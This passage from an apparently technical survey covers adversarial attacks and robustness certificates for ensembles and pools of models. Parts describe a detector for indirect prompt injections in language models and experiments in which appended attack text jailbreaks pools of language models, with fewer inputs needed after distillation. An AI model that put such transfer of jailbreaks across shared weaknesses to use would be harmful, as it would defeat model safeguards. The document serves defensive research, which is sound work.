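| ARC, random order | 51.43% | 52.13% | 0.70 |

Randomizing the order lowered BARRE's accuracy by 1.49 points and the independent members' accuracy by 0.99 points. BARRE's drop is about twice the lead that remains, so another such improvement to the attack could eliminate or reverse that lead. The lattice climber is an obvious candidate, since it reduced the accuracy of DVERGE ensembles much further than ARC did. However, the members of those ensembles had little robustness individually, so the difference between the two attacks is probably smaller here.

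A better attack could lower an ensemble's accuracy only to the average of its members' accuracies, because a mixture is never less robust than its members are on average. If the figures for single members are accurate, the true accuracy is between 48.6% and 51.4% for the independent ensemble and between 46.0% and 52.1% for BARRE. In the worst case, the independent ensemble would do about as well as the single network (48.7%), and BARRE would do worse. BARRE depends more on the attacker being unable to find shared perturbations, because it accepts weaker members in exchange for a larger gap between the ensemble's accuracy and its members' average.

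A developer who wants a randomized ensemble that takes little compute therefore has good reason to start with independent adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommended it as a baseline for future methods in 2022. At the time, an ensemble of eight ResNet-20 networks trained this way gained less than 3 points over a single network against attacks with an ℓ2 budget.

### Drawing several members at random

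A system can also draw a random group of members and combine their outputs. Suppose one perturbation fools six of ten members. A single random draw is then wrong 60% of the time, while a majority vote among three random members on a two-label task is wrong 67% of the time. If the perturbation fools four of the ten, the error rates are 40% and 33%. The random group's error rate always lies between those of a single draw and a full vote, and if the perturbation fools all ten members, the group is always wrong. Each possible group acts like one member of a larger randomized ensemble, so the same theory applies.

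Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) propose one such design, RESSAP, in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. It starts from an existing classifier and gives each input feature two scores. The importance score measures how much accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled among the examples. The robustness score is higher when small random noise in the feature changes accuracy less. RESSAP ranks the features by importance, by robustness and by the sum of the two. It trains each member on the top features from one of these rankings, with random noise added to the training data. For each prediction, it draws about a third of the members and adds up their class probabilities.

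The test used 600 synthetic points with ten features and two labels. The attack, Multi-Line Search, uses only the labels the system predicts for its inputs and finds the decision boundary along chosen directions by binary search. It succeeded every time against the original classifier, a support vector machine, and 32.5% of the time against RESSAP.

Random selection contributed little to this improvement. When Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues removed it, the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time, a difference of at most 19 of the 600 inputs. Removing feature selection raised the success rate to 51.5%. Random selection had a clearer effect on the number of queries. The attack needed more queries against RESSAP than against the original classifier in 78% of cases, compared with 66% without random selection.

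The experiment provides little evidence of how many members one perturbation can fool. Repeated halving relies on consistent outputs, and a system whose outputs vary randomly near the boundary can send the search in the wrong direction even if a shared perturbation exists. An attacker could counter this by submitting each query several times and taking the most common output. Every member built from the same ranking also uses that ranking's top feature, so an attacker can alter every member's input by changing just three features, the top one from each ranking. A white-box attack on all the members would show whether such changes can fool most of them at once.

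Combining predictions over many random subsets of the features can provide a firmer guarantee. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) cites proofs that the combined prediction cannot change if the attacker alters few enough features.

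## Can the number of fooled members be bounded by proof?

The attacks in the last section give only lower bounds on μmax. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, so it gives an upper bound. If an attack fools three of five equally weighted members and a certificate shows that no perturbation fools all five, μmax must be 0.6 or 0.8. When the two bounds are equal, the evaluator knows μmax exactly.

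Since finding μmax is NP-hard even for linear members, most certificates give only an upper bound, which may be higher than μmax. Some designs make the proof easier by restricting the input each member receives or where its decision boundaries can lie.

### The k-th smallest radius

Several methods can prove a safe radius for a single classifier, which is a distance within which no perturbation changes its correct answer. The simplest certificate for an ensemble needs only one such radius per member. With the radii in order, r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_M,

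a perturbation smaller than r_k fools at most k − 1 members

because every member from the k-th onwards is safe at that distance. Suppose five equally weighted members have safe radii of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can fool at most two of them, so μmax is at most 0.4. A majority vote is safe against any perturbation smaller than 0.5, the third radius. A member that is already wrong on the unaltered input has a radius of 0.

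Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, apply this argument to AEGIS, a detector for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for a language model to read and obey. The members of AEGIS are linear functions of the model's internal activations, one for each of several layers. In one version, each layer votes to flag a text if the layer's score reaches a threshold, and the system raises an alarm if at least Γ layers vote to flag it. On a harmless text, a layer's safe radius is the distance from its score to its threshold. A change to the activations that is smaller than the Γ-th smallest radius therefore can't cause a false alarm.

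That much is correct, but the proposition also states that the ensemble's radius is exactly the Γ-th smallest one. The proof doesn't show that a single change of this size can push Γ layers over their thresholds together, and this isn't always possible. Suppose an alarm needs votes from both of two layers, each with a radius of 1. If both layers respond to the same direction, a change of size 1 triggers both. If their directions are perpendicular, the attacker needs a change of size 1.41, and if they are opposite, no change triggers both. The Γ-th smallest radius is 1 in all three cases, so it is only a lower bound on the true radius.

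The proposition also covers only false alarms on harmless text, while an attacker usually wants the detector to miss an injection. It assumes that the attacker can add the same vector directly to the activations of every layer, which is impossible to do by editing a web page. It applies only to the version of AEGIS that counts votes, but by default AEGIS adds up the layers' scores.

The k-th radius bound does not account for the directions in which members are vulnerable. Even with exact radii, it equals the total weight of the vulnerable subset, which contains every member the attacker can fool separately. A matching penny gap therefore does not lower the bound.

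Jonas and Evans certified ensembles of five MNIST classifiers, each trained to resist attacks on only two of the ten digits. The member for 0 and 5, for example, was provably robust on 88.0% of images of those digits but on only 16.7% of all test images. Separate certificates proved almost nothing about the majority vote, because certifying the vote this way requires three certified members on the same image.

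Jonas and Evans got better results with a joint certificate. They merged the members into one larger network that outputs their average score, then applied a method for certifying single networks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they could certify 72.7% of test images for a single network trained to resist attacks on all digits. This rose to 78.1% for the best ensemble of two, 85.3% for five and 85.6% for ten. Each member had only five layers, and they acknowledge that their methods don't scale beyond tiny models.

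### When combined certificates are wrong

A loose certificate is still true, but combining members' certificates carelessly can produce a false one. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for cascades, which try their members in a fixed order and return the answer of the first one that can be certified at the given input. Earlier work treated that member's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade.

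A member's certificate does not always hold for the cascade, because a perturbation can change which member's answer the cascade returns. Suppose the first member has no certificate at x, so the cascade returns the second member's certified answer, "3". At a nearby input x′, the first member may have a valid certificate for "8", so the cascade returns "8". Both certificates are correct, but the cascade's answer has changed within the distance it certified as safe.

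Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such inputs and tried it on existing cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It succeeded on up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 97% on the test set, but its accuracy under attack was as low as 11%. In nearly all cases, the cascade was less robust than its best single member was certified to be.

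Weighted voting avoids the problem, and Mangal and colleagues prove that it keeps the certificates valid. If members with more than half of the weight have certificates for the same label, their votes can't change within the safe distance, so the ensemble's result can't change either.

### Members that read different features

A developer can also limit the count in advance by giving each member its own part of the input. In Feature Partition Aggregation, a method from Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, no two members read the same feature. The budget here is the number of features the attacker may change, by any amount. An attacker who changes s features can affect at most s members. If w of the T members are wrong without any attack, then

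μmax ≤ (w + s) / T

The vote has a similar guarantee. Each member the attacker fools takes one vote from the leading label and may add one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by up to two. The prediction is therefore safe as long as s is at most half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Suppose 115 members classify an image, with 60 votes for the right label and 35 for the runner-up. The attacker can change any 12 pixels without changing the result, since the worst outcome is 48 votes to 47. In that case 67 of the 115 members are wrong, including 20 that voted for other wrong labels before the attack.

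Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best guarantee on CIFAR-10 with 115 members, each of which saw only about nine of the 1,024 pixels, spread evenly across the image. On the median test image, with misclassified images counted as failures, an attacker could change any 13 pixels without changing the prediction. Randomized ablation, the leading alternative, combines predictions over many random subsets of the pixels and guaranteed 10. On two tabular data sets, one on weather and one on house prices, the medians were 4 and 3 features, compared with 1 for randomized ablation on each.

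The guarantee also covers attacks on training data. An attacker who controls one sensor could corrupt its readings in every training example and at prediction time, and still affect only one member.

Dividing the features among the members lowers accuracy, because no member can combine evidence from its own features with evidence from another member's. The CIFAR-10 ensemble classified 75.0% of unaltered images correctly with a median guarantee of 10 pixels, and 62.4% with a median guarantee of 13. Certifying an image took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, which evaluates up to 100,000 subsets. Training took about ten times as long on one machine, though developers can train the members in parallel.

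If members share features, one changed feature can affect several of them. The attacker then looks for the s features that do the most damage together, and Hammoudeh and Lowd show that finding the best guarantee becomes NP-hard in general. The approach also gives no useful guarantee against an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the attacker affect every member.

### Decision trees and boxes

Decision trees allow a more exact analysis even when they share features. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether feature 4 is at most 0.7, until it reaches a leaf, which determines the class. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, because each test limits the range of one feature. The inputs within an ℓ∞ budget of the original input also form such a box.

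Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use the property of boxes described earlier for ℓ∞ budgets: if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point. Along any one feature, each box is an interval. The interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, so some value lies between the last start and the first end, and every interval contains that value. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point in all the boxes. The property did not apply to the regions in the earlier example with boundaries 120 degrees apart, because those regions were not boxes.

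For trees, then, pairwise tests are enough. Chen and colleagues turn them into a graph problem:

1. Draw a node for every leaf whose box overlaps the attacker's budget.
2. Connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap.
3. Look for cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all connected to one another.

A clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds to a combination of answers that a single perturbation can produce. One can find μmax by keeping only the leaves with a wrong label, giving each the weight of its tree, and finding the clique with the largest total weight. Chen and colleagues use the scores at the leaves instead, because they study ensembles that add up scores.

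Finding the heaviest clique can still take exponential time. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time grows at most like n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The search is practical for a few trees or a few features, but not for hundreds of trees with 784 pixels as input features.

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute an upper bound on the attacker's best total score and tighten it in stages. They first assume that the attacker can choose the worst leaf of every tree independently. Next, they join the trees into small groups and allow only the leaf combinations that are possible within each group. They then keep merging the groups, and the bound becomes exact when only one is left.

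*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where merging tightens the bound. Three trees each compare the same feature with a threshold. The feature has the value 11, and the attacker can move it by up to 2. The first tree is wrong if the value is 10 or less, the second is wrong if it is above 12, and the attacker can't fool the third. Checked separately, two of the three trees are vulnerable, so the first stage can't rule out a wrong majority vote. Checking the first two together shows that the attacker can't fool both at once, because no value is both at most 10 and above 12. μmax is therefore 1/3, and the vote is safe.

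Chen and colleagues tested their method on nine data sets, each with an ordinary and a robustly trained ensemble, and stopped it after a few stages. The radius they proved was between 66% and 100% of the exact one. For a robustly trained ensemble of 200 trees on MNIST, they proved an accuracy of 78% against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, while the exact method took about ten minutes.

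### Trees with thresholds far apart

Calzavara and colleagues remove the need for a clique search by restricting the trees themselves. They call an ensemble large-spread if, for every feature,

|v − v′| > 2k

whenever v and v′ are thresholds for that feature in two different trees. Here k is the largest perturbation the attacker can make. Such an attacker can move a feature anywhere in a window of width 2k, from k below its original value to k above. Under the condition, this window never contains thresholds from two trees, so changing one feature can affect at most one tree.

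The smallest attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them without interference. What remains is to check whether the combined perturbation fits the budget. If δ₁, …, δ_j are the smallest attacks on j trees, the combined size is

- the largest of the individual sizes under the ℓ∞ norm
- √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_j‖²) under the ℓ2 norm

To check a majority vote among 101 trees, the algorithm finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts the sizes and combines the 51 smallest. The vote is safe exactly when the combined size exceeds k or fewer than 51 trees are vulnerable. For m trees with N nodes in total, the running time grows like N + m log m.

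Under the ℓ∞ norm, the k-th radius bound is exact for these ensembles. One perturbation can fool all the vulnerable trees at once, so the matching penny gap is always zero. Verification is fast because attacks on different trees never conflict, but this also means the ensemble gets no protection from such conflicts.

Even so, the large-spread ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones. Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary random forests, then selected trees with few conflicts and moved the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. The table gives their results for 101 trees at the largest ℓ∞ budget they tried on each data set, which was 0.0006 for spam pages and 0.015 for the others.

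| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 (MNIST) | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses (Fashion-MNIST) | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Spam pages (Webspam) | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The ranges appear where the existing verifier for ordinary ensembles ran out of time on some inputs. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that attacks are harder to build when thresholds are far apart. They also found that, on the malware and spam data, the large-spread ensembles relied more on features whose values are widely scattered, so an attacker has to change them more to cross a threshold. The digit classifier lost no measurable accuracy, while the spam classifier lost 9 percentage points and gained 1 point in robustness.

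Checking the large-spread digit ensemble on the whole test set took 129 seconds. The existing verifier took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size and still gave no answer for 190 images. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method to boosted ensembles, which add up the trees' scores.

These experiments use small budgets, and larger ones make the condition harder to satisfy. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of k = 0.1, thresholds for the same feature in different trees would have to be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees could use any one feature.

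### Noise as an infinite ensemble

Neural networks have no boxes to exploit, but adding random noise to their inputs provides another kind of certificate. The noisy copies of the network again form an infinite ensemble. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and a share q of these noisy copies is wrong on the unaltered input. Then one perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can fool at most a share

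Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ )

of the copies, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The noisy inputs that the network gets wrong form a region that contains a share q of the noise around x. A perturbation moves the centre of the noise, so more of the noise can fall into the region. Among all regions with the same share q, the increase is largest when the region is a half-space (everything beyond a straight boundary) and the attacker moves directly towards it. If q is 0.1, this boundary is 1.28σ from x. After the attacker moves the input by σ, the boundary is 0.28σ away, and about 39% of the noise falls beyond it. The table gives the bound for several values.

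| Share wrong without attack | ε = σ/2 | ε = σ | ε = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| 30% | 49% | 68% | 93% |

These figures are upper bounds on μmax for a system that makes each prediction with one random noise value. Randomized smoothing instead returns the most common label over the noise, so it is safe as long as the bound is below one half. This gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(1 − q), or 1.28σ when q is 0.1. Cohen and colleagues proved this result for single networks, and *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies it to ensembles.

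The bound requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure, and it is exact for a linear two-class classifier. It also holds if the system randomly draws both the noise and one of several networks, in which case q is the average error rate of all the noisy networks.

In practice an evaluator has to estimate q by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius, because no finite number of correct answers proves that q is zero. If the network classifies all 100,000 noisy inputs correctly, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence that q is below about 0.00007. The largest radius this sample can certify is then 3.8σ.

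More noise makes a perturbation of a given size matter less, but it also makes inputs harder to classify, which raises q.

### Certified ensembles of neural networks

Yang and colleagues ask when averaging several networks increases the certified radius. For a given wrong label, let m be the members' average margin, which is the score of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Let G be the length of the members' average gradient of this margin, and let β limit how fast the gradients of the scores can change. They prove that no perturbation smaller than r makes the average favour the wrong label if

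G ≤ m/r − βr

and that some perturbation does if G is greater than m/r + βr. For linear members β is 0, the two conditions meet, and the exact radius is m/G.

Suppose two linear members each have a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1. If the gradients point the same way, the length of their average, G, is 1, and the averaged score is safe up to a radius of 0.5. If they are perpendicular, G falls to 0.71 and the safe radius rises to 0.71. A bound based on the members' separate radii would give 0.5 in both cases.

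For ordinary networks, β is so large that the first condition certifies almost nothing. Averaging each network's scores over Gaussian noise limits β to 2/σ². Computing G precisely would still take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues use the theorem only to guide training. Their training method, DRT, rewards large margins and gradients that point in different directions. To certify an ensemble, they treat it as one classifier, add noise to its input and estimate q.

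On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, a single network had 21.9% certified accuracy. Averaging three networks raised this only to 24.2%, while three networks trained with DRT reached 30.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training method rather than from averaging. At a radius of 2.0, DRT raised certified accuracy from 16.0% to 20.3%.

Yang and colleagues describe DRT as lightweight, but *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) disputes this. DRT starts with fully trained networks and trains them further. On CIFAR-10, for example, each network gets 150 passes through the training images before DRT and another 150 during it. The gradient term also requires more memory.

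*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) varies the training noise instead. Each of the five networks in an ensemble learns from noisy images at its own noise level and from the softened output scores of a teacher network. One version weights the networks by their certified accuracy on separate data. Another takes the geometric median of their outputs, the point with the smallest total distance to them, so that a few extreme outputs can't dominate. The table compares both versions on CIFAR-10 with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble.

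| Noise σ | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Single network | 76% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | CEAR, weighted | 76% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | CEAR, median | 72% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Single network | 42% | 23% | 11% | 6% |
| 1.0 | SWEEN | 43% | 26% | 16% | 9% |
| 1.0 | CEAR, weighted | 47% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
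| 1.0 | CEAR, median | 46% | 29% | 18% | 12% |

The weighted version of CEAR helps most at large radii. At a radius of 1.5, it more than doubles the single network's certified accuracy. At the lower noise level, the median version does worse than SWEEN at both radii where the certificates work. Moving from the lower noise level to the higher one reduces every method's certified accuracy at radius 0 by between 26 and 34 percentage points, far more than the choice of ensemble adds.

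Sadig and colleagues did not include DRT in these comparisons. The single network in Yang and colleagues' experiments had a certified accuracy of 21.9% at a radius of 1.5, compared with 15% for the best CEAR ensemble. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the ensemble methods, but it suggests that how developers train each network matters at least as much as how they combine the networks.

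CEAR also has to run all five networks. Processing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 162 to 171 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for the single smoothed network.

These certificates protect the ensemble's combined answer but don't limit how many of its networks one perturbation can fool. The share q is taken over noisy copies of the whole ensemble, so a perturbation within the certified radius might still fool two or three of the five networks, as long as the combined answer stays right in most of those copies.

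## How many inputs does it take to compromise a whole pool of models?

So far, the attacker has had to fool one ensemble with one altered input. Organisations also deploy models separately, each for its own users, without combining their predictions by vote. An attacker who wants to compromise most of these models can use several inputs, and the effort depends on how many distinct inputs are needed.

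### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call their measure Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). For a pool of M models and a target share 1 − δ, it is

SAR = k* / M

where k* is the smallest number of inputs within the budget that together fool at least (1 − δ)M models. A model counts as fooled if at least one of the inputs fools it. If no collection of inputs reaches the target, the definition sets SAR to 1. A low score means that a few inputs are enough.

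In the earlier five-member example, one input fools members 1, 2 and 3, another fools members 3 and 4, and nothing fools member 5. The scores are:

| Target share of the pool | Inputs needed | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 100% | Impossible | 1 |

A pool in which every member needs its own input also gets the top score of 1 for full coverage, so that score can mean either that some member is robust or that no two members share a weakness. Suppose member 5 became vulnerable to one perturbation that fools no other member. Full coverage would then take three inputs, and SAR would fall from 1 to 0.6, even though no two members would share a new weakness.

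With equal weights, one input is enough exactly when μmax is at least 1 − δ. If it isn't, μmax still gives a lower limit, because no input fools more than M·μmax models:

k* ≥ (1 − δ) / μmax

The true number can be much higher. Suppose one input can fool at most half of a pool of ten models. If a second input fools the other half, two inputs fool the whole pool and SAR is 0.2. If each of the other five models needs its own input, fooling the whole pool takes six inputs and SAR is 0.6.

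Dividing by the number of models, M, makes SAR hard to compare across pools of different sizes. When one input fools every model, SAR is 0.17 for six models and 0.05 for twenty. Adding an exact copy of every model halves SAR, even though the attacker needs the same inputs as before.

### A set-cover problem

Finding k* is a version of set cover, the standard computer science problem of choosing, from a collection of sets, the fewest that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the models, and each allowed input corresponds to the set of models it fools. If the target is to fool less than 100% of the models, the problem becomes partial set cover. Both versions are NP-hard. The sets are also not known in advance, because an evaluator has to find an input and test it to learn which models it fools.

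Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which always takes the input that makes the most immediate progress:

1. Search for one input that fools as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. If it fools at least one, keep the input and remove the models it fools.
3. If it fools none, attack one remaining model alone. Keep the input if this works, and otherwise drop that model.
4. Repeat until the kept inputs reach the target or no models remain.

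In the first round every model remains, so step 1 is the search for μmax with equal weights. Later rounds repeat the search with zero weight on the models already fooled.

Even with a perfect search, the greedy algorithm can use more inputs than it needs. Suppose a pool has six models, and the attacker can find three inputs, which fool models {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The first two together fool all six. The greedy algorithm starts with the third because it fools four models, and then needs both of the others to fool models 3 and 6.

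Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste. Let τ be the target number of models, which is (1 − δ)M rounded up. Suppose the search in step 1 always fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best input would fool. If the target is reachable, the number k̂ that the algorithm returns satisfies

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k*

The proof tracks r, the number of models still needed to reach the target. Together, the k* inputs of the best solution fool at least r of the remaining models, so at least one of those inputs fools r/k* or more of them. The search finds an input that fools at least α times that many, so each round multiplies r by at most 1 − α/k*. After about (k*/α) ln τ rounds, r is below 1 and therefore zero.

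For six models, the factor is 2.8 with a perfect search and 4.6 with α = 1/2. These limits are not very informative for a pool this small, because the algorithm never keeps more than six inputs. Applying the proof's argument round by round gives a tighter limit. If two inputs can cover six models, the first greedy input fools at least three, the second fools at least two of the other three, and a third fools any model that remains. The same reasoning for the other values of k* shows that, with a perfect search, the greedy choice uses at most one extra input for six models and two for eight.

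The attack is therefore the larger source of uncertainty, because it may miss inputs that fool many models. No general limit on this error is possible in practice. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that, even for a single model, an efficient attack with any guaranteed α above zero would solve neural-network verification, which is NP-hard. So they treat the theorem as a way to separate the two kinds of error, not as a certificate.

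Both errors make the estimate too high, so the true SAR may be lower. A comparison between two pools can be wrong in either direction, because the attack may miss more in one than in the other.

Perdomo and Singer's game, in which the attacker draws an input at random, gives a lower bound on the number of inputs needed to cover the pool. If v is the highest success probability the attacker can guarantee against every model, full coverage takes at least 1/v inputs. An attacker with k* inputs that cover the pool could draw one of them with equal probability and fool every model at least 1/k* of the time, so v is at least 1/k*. For the three members with boundaries 120 degrees apart, where one input can fool any two but never all three, v is 2/3, which gives a lower bound of 1.5 inputs, while the actual minimum is two.

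### Digit classifiers with different amounts in common

The MNIST experiments began with three pools of 20 classifiers. The least diverse pool contained small networks with one hidden layer that differed only in their starting weights. The classifiers in the second pool also differed in training data and regularisation. The third pool added several designs of convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that SAR was substantially higher for this most varied pool than for the other two at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and remained higher at larger budgets.

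The size of that lead depends on the attack, which was PGD on the average loss of the remaining models. This attack may miss more shared perturbations in a varied pool, where the models' gradients are more likely to conflict. Running the lattice climber in step 1 would show how much of the lead is real. Some of the lead may also come from convolutional networks being harder to fool individually, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the models as similarly robust on their own.

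The second experiment tested the effect of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher was a ResNet-18 with 99.5% accuracy, which labelled 240,000 images of digits from a related collection. After the 20 varied classifiers had trained further on these labels, it took fewer inputs to fool 85% of them, although each one was about as easy to fool as before.

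The students in this experiment share both a teacher and a set of 240,000 images. Training them on the same images with the original labels would show how much the teacher's predictions contribute. Distillation may also have aligned the students' gradients. PGD on the average loss would then miss fewer shared perturbations, and the estimate of k* would fall even if k* did not.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

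Comparing students directly with their teachers gives better evidence that students inherit their teachers' weaknesses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) altered ImageNet photographs to fool a ResNet-50 teacher, then tested the successful ones on ResNet-18 networks. These images fooled a network trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method.

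Ojha and colleagues tested whether distillation had made students easier to fool in general. Using another teacher and student, both from the VGG family, they attacked the student with images made against an unrelated network. These images fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often, so the distilled student's extra weakness was specific to images made against its teacher. The effect was modest, and it disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network.

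How well adversarial examples transfer from teacher to student also depends on what the student copies. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) found that they transferred much more when the student imitated the teacher's internal attention maps than when it imitated the outputs. Developers who distil a language model usually have only the teacher's text. Even so, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that training one language model on another's harmless outputs makes the two share more weaknesses, and that models with similar internal representations share more weaknesses in general.

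These results are about a student and its teacher, whereas SAR depends on how much the students' weaknesses overlap. Two students could inherit different weaknesses from the teacher and have no more in common than before.

### Language models with the same teachers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then measured SAR for pools of language models before and after distillation. The inputs were harmful requests with text added by an attack, and a model counted as compromised if an automatic classifier judged its answer harmful. One pool had six models (five Qwen and one Llama), and the other had eight models from five providers. For distillation, the models in both pools were trained first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the mean number of inputs per request.

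| Pool | Target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | All | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number of inputs needed for full coverage fell by 47% in the six-model pool and by 29% in the eight-model pool. Most of the drop came with the second teacher in the six-model pool and with the first teacher in the eight-model pool, so neither teacher had a consistently larger effect. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same downward trend with other attacks.

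The six models already had a great deal in common before they shared a teacher. Compromising half of the pool took a mean of 1.22 inputs, so a single input was enough on at least 78% of requests. This may be because five of the six models came from one family.

In a separate test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tracked ten smaller models as they trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. SAR for a target of 85% fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of single-model attacks that fail, fell by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier, after a twentieth of a pass through the training data rather than about a seventh. The researchers conclude that SAR is the more sensitive indicator of risk to the pool.

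### Shared weaknesses or weaker models?

SAR can fall when a model that used to resist every attack becomes vulnerable, even if the models share no more weaknesses than before. The means in the table count a request as six or eight inputs whenever the attack cannot reach the target. In the extreme case where one input always fools all six models unless some model resists every attack, the original mean of 3.258 would imply that 45% of requests had a resistant model, and the final mean of 1.728 would imply 15%. The entire fall would then come from individual models becoming easier to fool.

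This is a realistic concern for the six-model pool. Its original members were base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. A base model's answer can be judged harmless just because it is useless. Distillation from a reasoning model probably makes the answers more coherent, and therefore more often harmful. Further training on unrelated text can also weaken refusals in models that have safety training.

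The comparison of 15.0% with 5.3% does not rule this out either, because SAR has a threshold and average individual robustness does not. In a pool of ten, a target of 85% means fooling nine models. Suppose that two models resist every attack on half of the requests, and four do on the other half. The target is then always out of reach, so SAR is 1, and average individual robustness is 30%. Now suppose that on a third of the requests with only two resistant models, one of those two becomes vulnerable to an input that fools no other model. If one input already fools the other eight, two inputs reach the target on those requests, and SAR there falls to 0.2. Overall, SAR falls by 13% and individual robustness by 6%, even though no two models share a new weakness.

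An evaluator could avoid the problem by counting inputs only on requests where every model is individually vulnerable both before and after distillation. Reporting the share of unreachable targets separately would also help. To test the effect of sharing a teacher, an evaluator could distill one group of models from a single teacher and an otherwise identical group from a different teacher for each model. If SAR fell equally in both groups, the shared teacher would not be the cause.

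With only six or eight models, a change in one can move the average a long way. In an additional comparison of eight models and their descendants from Claude Opus, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues selected the worst requests separately for each pool, 25 for the parents and 22 for the descendants, so the two scores are for different sets of requests.

### Correlated errors without an attacker

Research on algorithmic monoculture addresses a related problem involving ordinary mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that one shock could harm them all, as one disease can destroy a field of identical crops. They prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns hiring the best remaining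 candidate. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice, subject to the same errors, whereas an independent ranking would give a fresh assessment. Each firm can rationally prefer the shared algorithm because it is more accurate, yet both can end up with worse hires on average.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the idea to systems that share components such as training data. Their measure includes a correction that SAR lacks:

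homogenization = observed rate at which all systems fail a person / product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each fail 20% of people independently, all three fail the same person 0.8% of the time. If the observed rate is 4%, the ratio of observed to expected failures is 5. Making every system less accurate does not by itself raise this ratio. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably increased it. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the model was adapted. An evaluator could correct SAR similarly by comparing it with the score of a simulated pool whose models are individually as vulnerable but fail independently.

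A shared teacher is only one possible reason for language models to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models as agents in financial markets, capability predicted correlated failures, but a shared provider did not. Distillation can make a model more capable, so it might increase shared failures regardless of the teacher.

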